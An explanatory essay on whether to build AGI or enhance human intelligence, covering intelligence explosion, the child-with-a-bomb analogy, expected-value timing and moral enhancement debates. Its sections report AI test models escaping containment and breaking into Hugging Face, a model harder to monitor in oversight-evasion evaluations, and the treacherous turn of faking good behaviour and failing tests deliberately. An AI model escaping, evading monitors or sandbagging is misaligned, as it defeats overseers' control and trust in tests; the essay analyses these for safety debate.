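# Whether to build AGI or enhance human intelligence at all

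## The decision and its options

Two technologies raise the question of whether people should create minds more capable than their own. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across nearly all kinds of intellectual work. The other is cognitive enhancement, the raising of human intelligence beyond its normal range by drugs, brain implants, embryo selection or gene editing. Either could lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Supporters hope that such minds would cure diseases and solve problems that have defeated human researchers. Opponents fear that a mind far more capable than its makers would escape their control and could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that kills all humans or permanently ends their prospects.

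Whether anyone should build such a mind is a separate question from how to build one safely, though people often conflate them. Safety is largely a technical matter, and its central problem for machines is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Even if engineers solved alignment completely, it would remain an open question whether people want to live alongside machines that do everything better than they do. A government could also judge alignment unsolved and go ahead anyway because it expected AI to save more lives through new cures than it would take. The common comparison of humanity to a child holding a dangerous tool is about whether to build, as are current proposals for a legal ban.

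### Good's intelligence explosion

Much of the worry about control comes from an argument that superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than human engineers could. That machine could then design a still better one, and so on. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

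The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is easily left out. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes the passage at the start of a philosophical analysis of it, but ends the quotation just before those words.

Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built, and the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. But the paper also raises a doubt about building one at all. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, Good reckoned that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

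Good's argument is weakest where it assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis holds and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But in another case that Chalmers sketches, a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, and intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Good's reasoning doesn't establish which of these curves real machines would follow. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems turn out not to be better designers.

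Nobody has a scale, either, on which "10% more intelligent" has a clear meaning for machines. Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing general intelligence with a specific ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. Other abilities then grow only to the extent that they correlate with that one. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and suspects that wisdom may track intelligence less closely than calculation does. If that is right, an intelligence explosion could produce minds that are brilliant at engineering but no better than their makers at judging what to do with it.

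The same loop could in principle work with people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way through it. He thought it more likely that no ceiling existed. Chalmers also allows that an enhanced brain might discover enhancement methods that ordinary brains would miss.

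Genetic enhancement is slow because an enhanced child needs about two decades to become a researcher, while a new AI system can start work on its successor as soon as it is running. The 49 steps in the example above would take more than 1,200 years at 25 years a generation, but only about four years at one month a generation. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom studied embryo selection, one of the nearer-term methods, in 2014. According to *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their study, selection alone may have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, though large effects could build up over several generations.

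Iterated embryo selection, a proposed technique, would shorten the wait. Laboratories would select among embryos, derive eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the chosen ones, combine these into new embryos and select again. Several generations would take a fraction of one human childhood, as the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains. The main obstacle is deriving the eggs and sperm. Even if laboratories overcame it, the resulting people would have to grow up before they could improve on the process.

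Drugs and implants avoid this delay because they act on adults. But they still rely on a biological brain, whose speed and perhaps architecture are limited, so Chalmers expects brain enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Good's loop therefore applies only weakly to enhanced humans. It could produce a few slow rounds of improvement, or possibly one large jump, but a runaway process would probably need non-biological hardware.

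### The five options

Most positions in the debate come down to one of five courses, or to a combination of them.

- Build now, as fast as the technology allows.
- Build later. A halt that is meant to end, after a set time or when some condition is met, is a pause. Its price is the cost of delay: the deaths, suffering and lost benefits that accrue while a useful technology is withheld. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stresses this price. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day.
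- Never build. A deliberate decision not to develop a technology that people could develop goes by the name of relinquishment.
- Build something narrower, such as AI that is superhuman at designing drugs and useless at most other things. This is coherent because breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, as Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out, whereas the first large language models were general and barely articulate.
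- Enhance people first, and leave the decision about machines, or the work of building them, to the people who result. Some philosophers would put moral enhancement ahead of this: improving people's moral motives, such as altruism and the sense of justice, by biological means.

Supporters of a ban, meaning a legal prohibition with no set end, may disagree about which of these options they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with the transition. On his reading, they support a legal ban but intend to "build later", using the "enhance people first" approach. Someone who thinks that humans should never share the world with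 a superior mind could also support the same treaty.

### Expected value, and whose interests count

Several arguments for and against these options are calculations of expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, Bostrom's round figure for the average person alive today, and superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Suppose also, for illustration, that launching superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone at once. This person's expected remaining life would be 0.9 × 1,400 + 0.1 × 0 = 1,260 years with the launch, compared with 40 years without it. They would not benefit from waiting 50 years for the risk to fall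 to 1%, because they would be dead by then.

This calculation takes the existing-people view, which philosophers call person-affecting and which counts only the interests of people alive now. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, and on that view the same numbers favor waiting. The most important factor becomes whether there will be later generations at all. The probability that there will be is 90% if we launch today and 99% if we launch in 50 years. Waiting loses very little, because 50 years is a tiny part of a future that could last for millions of years.

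The impersonal view does not always favour waiting, though, because other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, continue in the meantime. In this example, waiting is better only if those dangers have less than about a 9% chance of ending humanity during the 50-year wait.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the existing-people view throughout. In the forum version, Bostrom explains that the original plan also covered the impersonal view, which was left out because of length, and that the follow-up "might never get done". Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk. So two people who differ on which view to take can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to launch. Nobody has measured the risk from superintelligence, and the 10% and 1% above are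 made up, so they may disagree about the probabilities too.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

On 3 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI, and that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it. Astra works directly inside other software, where it can lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) lists its results at release: 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, which places an agent in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goals itself, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one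 that preserved its reasoning between requests. Within days of the release OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger, unreleased model produced the proposed proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it; outside experts were still examining it when AGI Society wrote on 10 September. OpenAI has since released a stronger version of Astra. Control of these models has not kept pace with their capabilities. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from their enclosed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight.

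Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and Brockman offered none. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses a looser standard and told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Stricter standards give a later date. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems tested in 2025 did not meet this standard and were notably weak in long-term memory. Those systems are much older than Astra, however.

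Forecasts vary just as widely. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on how to score such predictions, compares two. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts AGI for 2027 but does not define it. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026 before Astra came out, gives a median date of 2050. It defines AGI as beating the top tenth of human experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 may therefore reflect disagreement about what the term covers rather than about what machines will do.

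The decision about AGI may therefore already be partly about whether to continue. If Brockman is right, it is too late to choose "never build" in its plain sense. A government that wanted that outcome would have to withdraw systems that people already use, and the remaining choices are how widely to deploy them and whether to train their successors. Even if Brockman is wrong, AGI is close enough on some definitions that a decision to wait would have to come soon to make a difference.

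People can still choose whether to build superintelligence. AI has surpassed every human mathematician on particular problems, but superintelligence would have to surpass people in "nearly every field," and no released model does. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first made AGI a goal, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster. Part of Good's loop has nonetheless begun. OpenAI told reporters that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which Fried reports as a first for the company.

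## The comparison with a child given a dangerous tool

People who think humanity should wait often compare it to a child holding something dangerous. The best-known version comes from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a book about how machine intelligence might escape human control. Bostrom writes that before an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb", and that people are "not ready now and will not be ready for a long time". A sensible child would put the bomb down, back out of the room and fetch an adult, but Bostrom doubts that humanity can do the same. He argues that there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and one of them is bound to press the button. There is no adult in sight, and running away would not help because the blast would reach everywhere.

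The passage comes at the end of the book, after a list of recommendations that includes research on controlling AI and perhaps biological cognitive enhancement. Its moral is that people should become as competent as they can, as if preparing for a difficult exam. Bostrom repeated the point when interviewed for The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (2015), comparing humanity to "an infant or a teenager" with increasingly powerful instruments. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, now speaks similarly of a technological adolescence. Bostrom wanted humanity to grow up faster and did not want AI research to stop.

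### The argument in steps

Others use the image to argue for withholding AI. Set out in full, their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The tool's power exceeds the user's understanding of it.
2. Nobody can undo a serious mistake with it.
3. So the user cannot learn to handle it by trial and error.
4. So someone should withhold the tool until the user is mature.

Step 1 is largely true of AI. Developers train large models instead of writing out their rules, and often cannot explain why a model does what it does. But people have used many things safely without understanding them. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and this was safe because a bad batch did little harm. Not understanding a tool is a reason to withhold it only when mistakes could do great harm, so step 1 gives little support for withholding AI without step 2.

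For AI, the irreversible mistake is letting it take over. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, says that an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" when it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. If such an AI tries, nobody gets a second attempt. But an irreversible mistake can still be very unlikely. People drink from a new bottle of water without hesitating, even though it might contain a deadly poison and whoever drank it would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

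Whether a mistake would be irreversible also depends on how much power the rest of the world keeps. Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over, and should try to. Preventing a group of AIs from gaining that ability together would be harder, because defending against a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, and the two might cooperate. If AIs grabbed power separately and months apart, humans would have more time to contain each one. Step 2 is therefore true of only some ways of deploying AI.

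Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because people can practise on something less dangerous. Children learn to cut with blunt scissors. Carlsmith points out that the Moon landing worked at the first attempt because engineers had already learned enough where the stakes were lower. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes something similar for early AGI. Safeguards would let developers catch and correct a misaligned model, much as bumpers in a bowling alley keep a child's first throws out of the gutter.

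Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advocates a global ban, accepts that people can learn from weaker systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he worries that people will have only crude methods when the first critical try comes. He does not claim that alignment would be impossible with a century of work and unlimited retries. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares the problem to the Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications. France had learned a great deal from the First World War, but not enough to stop Germany in 1940. One reader replied that Germany also had only one attempt and succeeded.

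So the dispute over step 3 is about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones, and historical examples can't settle that. *Superintelligence* opens with a fable in which a flock of sparrows goes looking for an owl to raise as a helper. Two or three stay behind to work out how to tame one, which is hard without an owl to practise on. AI researchers now have the equivalent of owlets, weaker systems they can practise on, which they did not have when the book came out in 2014. They still don't know whether the methods that work on these systems will work on stronger ones.

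### Who would take the tool away

Step 4 assumes that someone can withhold the tool. If a child finds a bomb, the bomb already exists and the problem is how to limit the harm. If an adult gives the child the bomb, the adult is at fault and could have prevented the harm by refusing. AI doesn't fit either case well, because the children are building the bomb. They could choose not to build it, but no single adult is responsible for stopping them.

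The second story fits the general public's situation better, because AI companies understand the risks of their products better than their customers do. But the companies have never handled superintelligence either, so they lack the experience that an adult would have with the tool.

The adult in the comparison has both maturity and authority. A government has the authority to take AI away from its developers, but its officials have no more experience with superintelligence than the developers do. Goertzel (2015), in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, reads Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps restricting it to a small set of government-approved researchers. In the terms of the comparison, a few children would keep the bomb while officials locked the others out. This could reduce the number of people able to set it off, but the approved researchers would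 be no more mature than before.

Without an adult, "withhold" has to mean that people restrain themselves or first create an authority strong enough to restrain everyone. What each child should do then depends on how many children there are. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the bomb may still go off, possibly in less careful hands. The danger alone therefore doesn't show that any particular company or country should stop. It still supports a halt by everyone, although that gets harder to arrange as the number of developers grows.

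### What waiting does

Unlike a child, humanity does not become wiser merely because time passes. Even changes that improve people can increase AI risk. Bostrom told The Register that as countries grow richer, they tend to become more decent and have better rule of law. But faster growth may also bring more investment in AI, which leaves less time to prepare. He couldn't say which effect was larger.

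A pause is therefore only as useful as what people do during it. A child can simply be told to wait until they are older, but supporters of a pause have to say what work people should do in the meantime. Alignment research is one candidate. Enhancing people is another, though some philosophers think humanity's moral immaturity is also a reason not to make people more intelligent.

The comparison also leaves out the harm of delay. A child loses nothing by going without a bomb, whereas people will die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom conceded in 2014 that on the existing-people view there is more reason to hurry. In his 2026 paper on timing, he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If that is the better comparison, someone could accept steps 1 to 3 and still reject step 4. The deaths count most heavily against never building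 superintelligence, because under a permanent ban they would continue indefinitely. A pause of a year or two that made superintelligence much safer could easily be worth it.

### Humans as the weaker party

A trained adult can store a bomb safely for years because it doesn't do anything by itself, but a superintelligence might act by itself. Professionals were in charge of the models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. So even a mature user would be safe only if the AI had suitable motives or reliable limits. This weakens the case for building a superintelligence and keeping it locked up until people are wiser. But a tool that acts by itself could also refuse a foolish order.

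In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reverses the comparison by likening humans to gorillas. Humans' only advantage over gorillas is intelligence, yet the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* recounts a similar comparison by the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which engineers building a dam flood an anthill because they have other priorities.

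The child and gorilla comparisons support different conclusions. A child will grow up and may then be fit to use the tool, which suggests waiting to build AGI. But if the danger is the gap in intelligence, as in the gorilla comparison, people can't remove it by becoming wiser. The natural conclusion is then never to build AGI, unless people can close the gap by enhancing themselves or can give the AI the right motives. Bostrom thinks giving it the right motives is possible in principle because "we get to build the stuff". Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. Even if people succeeded, they would depend on the AI's continued goodwill, as gorillas in a well-run reserve depend on the rangers, and some people would refuse to build it for that reason alone.

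The AI researcher Yorick Wilks doubts that a superintelligence would be a threat. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he complains that Bostrom never explains where values hostile to humans would come from. Most religions have worshipped the creator of humanity, and Wilks thinks a superintelligence might feel the same way about its own creators, even if it realised they were less intelligent.

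But Bostrom argues that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that a wide range of goals would give an AI reasons to acquire resources, including ones that humans need. Hawking's engineers likewise harm the ants without any malice toward them. Reverence for humanity is one possible goal among many, and Wilks doesn't explain why an AI would end up with that one. Still, Bostrom's argument shows only that a superintelligence could easily be dangerous, and neither it nor the gorilla comparison establishes how likely that is.

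### Danaher's objection

Bostrom argues that good behavior in a closed test environment may not show that an AI is safe to release. An AI with unfriendly goals might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once they could no longer stop it, which he calls the treacherous turn. It might even fail tests deliberately to hide how capable it was.

In the 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reply with a defence of belief in God. Some critics of religion argue that a good God would not allow the seemingly pointless suffering in the world. Sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons humans can't grasp, so the suffering may only seem pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that an AI's good behaviour may be misleading. Danaher points out that if a dangerous AI could always hide its nature, no record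 of safe behaviour could show that an AI was safe. On this reasoning, he adds, no one in 2015 could rule out that Google's self-driving car was already hiding that it was dangerous.

This could mean that the treacherous turn is an absurd idea, like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow, and that people should go back to trusting careful tests. Or it could mean that Bostrom isn't worried enough, and that people should shut down all AI research now. Danaher doesn't choose between these. If the second is right, anyone who wants proof of safety first would have to wait forever, since no evidence could end the pause. The objection might also apply to radically enhanced people. Danaher exempts ordinary human friends because an AI could deceive others more thoroughly and for much longer than they can, but an enhanced person might be able to do the same.

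The best reply is that tests can be informative even if an AI might deceive the testers. A pass is evidence of safety whenever a dangerous AI is less likely to pass than a safe one, so Danaher's dilemma arises in full only if deception is nearly perfect. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that dangerous models pass 60% of the time. One pass then lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 37.5%, and ten independent passes lower it to about 0.6%. Ten real passes would be much less reassuring, because real tests aren't independent, and a dangerous model that passes one will probably pass others like it.

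*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes Goertzel's argument that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". If so, an AI with bad values would probably give itself away while it was still weak, which some people call the "sordid stumble". Bostrom, by contrast, allows for only a brief moment between an AI first thinking of deceiving people and learning to hide that thought.

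The July break-in looks more like a stumble than a treacherous turn. A perfect deceiver would have waited until nobody could stop it, whereas OpenAI found out what its models had done and disclosed it. So tests can reveal dangerous behaviour in current models. That is weaker evidence about the models that pass, because nobody knows how many of them are hiding something. If newer models keep getting harder to monitor, as Astra was, passing will be weaker evidence of safety with each generation unless the tests also improve. Danaher's worry is overstated for today's models, but it could be right about much stronger ones.

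### What would count as being ready

Adults can tell when a child is ready for a tool because they have used it themselves. Nobody has used a superintelligence, so people would need another standard. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's last chapter, one reader suggested that humanity will be ready when it no longer learns only in hindsight. Developers could test this by publishing predictions, before training each new model, of how it might misbehave and which safeguards would catch it. Outsiders would then check the results. A long record of good predictions across several generations of models would be real evidence of understanding, though it might not carry over to a superintelligence.

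People can be ready to begin a project before they have solved every problem it involves. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) distinguishes unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they can't. The engineers who began work on the Moon landing faced many problems of the first kind. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about whether alignment is also of the first kind. A rational expectation of solving alignment eventually might justify continued research, but launching a superintelligence would require having the solution already, because the launch would be irreversible.

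Knowledge might not be enough, however. Bostrom worried about the mismatch between the power of the tool and "the immaturity of our conduct", and someone can understand a bomb perfectly and still be reckless with it. He imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on an AI and is close to success when it learns that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. A mature project would abandon its design, while an immature one would find reasons to doubt the news. Most developers would presumably promise to abandon theirs, so the promise is weak evidence of maturity. A developer that had already given up a valuable system because of a warning it could have ignored would be much more convincing.

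## The argument against making people smarter before making them better

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that raising human intelligence could be a mistake unless people's morals improve too. They developed the case in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Their argument counts against enhancing human intelligence before building AGI, even as preparation for AI.

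*Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris 2010) quotes the original argument before attacking it. The argument is that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups, and eventually single people, gain the means to harm millions, and in a population of billions, a few people will want to. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and give people those means sooner. Moral enhancement could reduce the danger, but nobody knows how to do it on the scale required. Until somebody does, scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement makes things worse still in that respect.

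Persson and Savulescu most fear ultimate harm, an event that would make "worthwhile life forever impossible on this planet". This is close to an existential catastrophe but also covers other animals, so a plague that killed only humans might not qualify. Agar, in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, notes that their book's most prominent example is climate change. Slowing climate change takes a modest moral improvement in billions of ordinary people, whereas preventing lone terrorists from releasing an engineered plague takes a drastic improvement in a handful of dangerous people. Persson and Savulescu's 2008 case against cognitive enhancement rests mainly on the plague.

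### How the premises hold up

Persson and Savulescu argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many lives at once. Harris finds the claim "totally implausible". In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa probably saved all 290 people on a flight to Detroit by overpowering a man who was trying to blow it up, and smallpox vaccination has saved far more people.

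Persson and Savulescu reply that someone can save lives only when there is a threat to avert, which is rare, but can kill on any day. The campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country. Releasing a modified strain at major airports could kill as many people as the campaign saved, much faster and without the research that a vaccine takes. A life also depends on many conditions at once, so removing one is enough to end it, but securing one isn't enough to preserve it. A nuclear power could therefore end worthwhile life for good, but nobody could guarantee that it continues.

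This premise holds as a claim about what one person can do alone, but it is weaker as a prediction about whole societies. Persson and Savulescu themselves observe that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it. Those measures work without changing anyone's moral character.

The spread of destructive power is harder to measure. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) counts only about two people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, it uses as a proxy the roughly 180,000 people who published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. But the estimate assumes a weapon based on a technique that nobody has yet described, and an attacker would also have to produce and deliver it.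 It is plausible that more people are gaining this kind of power, but the 180,000 figure is a guess about a future danger, not a count of people who could end civilisation now.

The 2008 paper focuses on wicked people. Harris answers that fools are dangerous too, and quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu agree, and in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) they go further, granting that people rarely do harm for its own sake and expecting catastrophe to come from selfish aims, side effects and mistakes. That makes the premise easier to believe, since nobody has to want a catastrophe. But it weakens the case for moral enhancement as the remedy, because a kind researcher could still cause a catastrophe by accident, for example by dropping a vial.

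Both sides accept that cognitive enhancement would speed up science. Harris's argument relies on this as much as his opponents' does, because the cures he hopes for depend on faster research. But AI now speeds up research too, so keeping people at their present intelligence would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge less than it would have in 2008.

### The arithmetic of a few dangerous people

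Sotos gives a formula for this kind of risk. If E people can each cause the catastrophe, and each has the same chance P of doing so in any year, the chance of avoiding it for y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). For example, if 10,000 people could do it and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, the chance of a safe year is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%, which leaves a yearly risk of about 9.5%.

| People able to do it | Chance for each, per year | Risk per year | Years until the total risk reaches 50% |
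|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 0.7 |

Having ten times as many capable people raises the total risk about as much as making each of them ten times as dangerous. This is because, when each person's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on that chance multiplied by the number of people. Nobody knows either number. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of the 180,000 authors had a one-in-a-million chance per year, the total risk would reach 50% in under four years. With only two such people, it would take about 350,000 years.

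The formula also treats everyone as equally dangerous, which is unrealistic. If 9,990 of the 10,000 people are harmless and the other ten have a 1% chance each, the yearly risk is still 9.6%, and making the 9,990 kinder would not lower it. The treatment has to reach the people least likely to ask for it. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement "would be compulsory", a line that Harris quotes with alarm.

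Even a compulsory programme would not prevent accidents. P covers every reason someone might set off the catastrophe, so if half of P comes from error, eliminating malice would only reduce the yearly risk from 9.5% to 4.9%.

Cognitive enhancement could raise or lower E. More people might learn to make a plague, but cleverer scientists might also produce vaccines faster, and E includes only people who could get a plague past the world's defences. Harris expects defence to benefit, while Persson and Savulescu expect attack to stay ahead because it is easier. Both sides argue from examples, so the claim that cognitive enhancement would raise the overall risk is the least secure part of the argument.

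Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 1% and rises in proportion to the number of people capable of causing one. If that number grows by 2% a year, the total risk reaches 50% after about 43 years. If cognitive enhancement doubles the growth rate to 4%, this happens after about 33 years. Holding enhancement back would delay this by about ten years, which is useful only if people use the time to make catastrophe less likely.

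### The cost of waiting

Harris objects that while people wait for moral enhancement, others will die of causes that faster science might have prevented. Even if he is right, the added risk from enhancing cognition first could outweigh those deaths, depending on its size. Suppose that cognitive enhancement would save a million lives a year. With about eight billion people alive, an extra 1-in-8,000 yearly risk of killing everyone would cancel that gain on the existing-people view. Adding a dozen or so people like the 10,000 in the example above would create that much risk. On the impersonal view, an even smaller risk would outweigh the lives saved.

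Persson and Savulescu reply that they never asked anyone to delay cognitive enhancement. They claimed only that progress is worse in one respect, and they say a pause would make little sense because moral enhancement itself needs more science. "Why can't we have both?" they ask. Harris's reading had some basis, though. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, quote the 2008 paper as finding reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future".

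Fenton had already argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that moral enhancement by drugs or genes needs major scientific advances, so the same research might save humanity or destroy it. Stopping that research would give up the chance of moral enhancement and leave today's weapons in place.

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu compared further progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton objects that the prize is small only for people who already live well, and is large for those who struggle with disease or crop failure. Faster science might also prevent a disaster such as severe climate change, in which case forgoing progress risks everything too. This second objection is effective because Persson and Savulescu give survival special weight. If progress and waiting both threaten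 survival, that weight no longer favours waiting, and people have to estimate the two risks.

*The current debate*, a later commentary, judges that Persson and Savulescu replied well to Fenton overall but left this dilemma unanswered. It proposes enhancing cognition and morality together. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2024 that humanity may also need cognitive enhancement, so people can predict the consequences of their actions more accurately.

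### Whether the two enhancements come apart

Carter and Gordon deny that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate aims. They think cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which takes more than a lot of knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can't make everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people but lacks wisdom, which includes knowing how to live well. Carter and Gordon regard wisdom as both a cognitive and a moral good. If so, cognitive enhancement in this sense would bring some moral improvement and be less dangerous than Persson and Savulescu think.

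This argument is persuasive about what people should want from enhancement, but it does little to reduce the risk. A drug that improved memory and concentration would help someone design a plague whether or not it counted as enhancement. Carter and Gordon also accept that people can know what is right and fail to do it.

Their argument that moral enhancement needs a cognitive part is stronger. Persson and Savulescu (2017) largely agree in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*. They want people to use moral reasoning to decide whom a stronger altruism should cover, and biomedical treatment to help them act on the answer.

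### A two-stage proposal

Delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready may also delay moral enhancement, because the researchers who could develop it would have to work without cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), call this a "spinning wheel of delays." They propose that at first only researchers working on moral enhancement should receive new forms of cognitive enhancement, after psychological screening. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could volunteer for it, and only people who had taken it could have cognitive enhancement.

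One of the researchers might be dangerous. Gordon and Ragonese answer that the worry is people who want to destroy humanity, not ordinary dishonesty, and that such people would be extremely rare in a small, screened group. The formula partly supports them. A thousand researchers with a one-in-a-million chance each would create a yearly risk of 0.1%, compared with 63% for 100,000 unscreened people who are each ten times as dangerous. But 0.1% is eight times the 1-in-8,000 risk that would cancel out the benefit of saving a million lives a year. Gordon and Ragonese also concede that the new drugs might leak to the public and that enhancement could widen inequality, but they consider these risks smaller than the risk of having no moral enhancement at all.

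More seriously, their rules control who becomes cleverer but not who can use the resulting discoveries. Someone planning a plague could decline both treatments and still read the published papers. The proposal would therefore also need controls on dangerous research, and good controls would reduce the risk even if nobody was enhanced.

### Power over people's motives

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), thinks governments would be much more likely to misuse moral enhancement than to use it well. A drug that reliably changed motives could make citizens docile, which is probably easier than making them good. Rulers could also use a bogus science of morality to certify their own superiority, and critics would find it hard to refute. Sparrow also asks why people who are too immoral to be trusted with existing technologies should be trusted with this one.

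Harris objected that people who can't do wrong aren't free. Persson and Savulescu answered that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as people who are already virtuous, and would be just as free. Sparrow's objection is about who does the enhancing. Persson and Savulescu imagined a "God machine" that would intervene only when someone was about to choose a seriously immoral act. Sparrow compares the people under its control to slaves whose kindly master could interfere with them at any time, even if he never does. Sparrow accepts that people who choose to enhance themselves can remain free.

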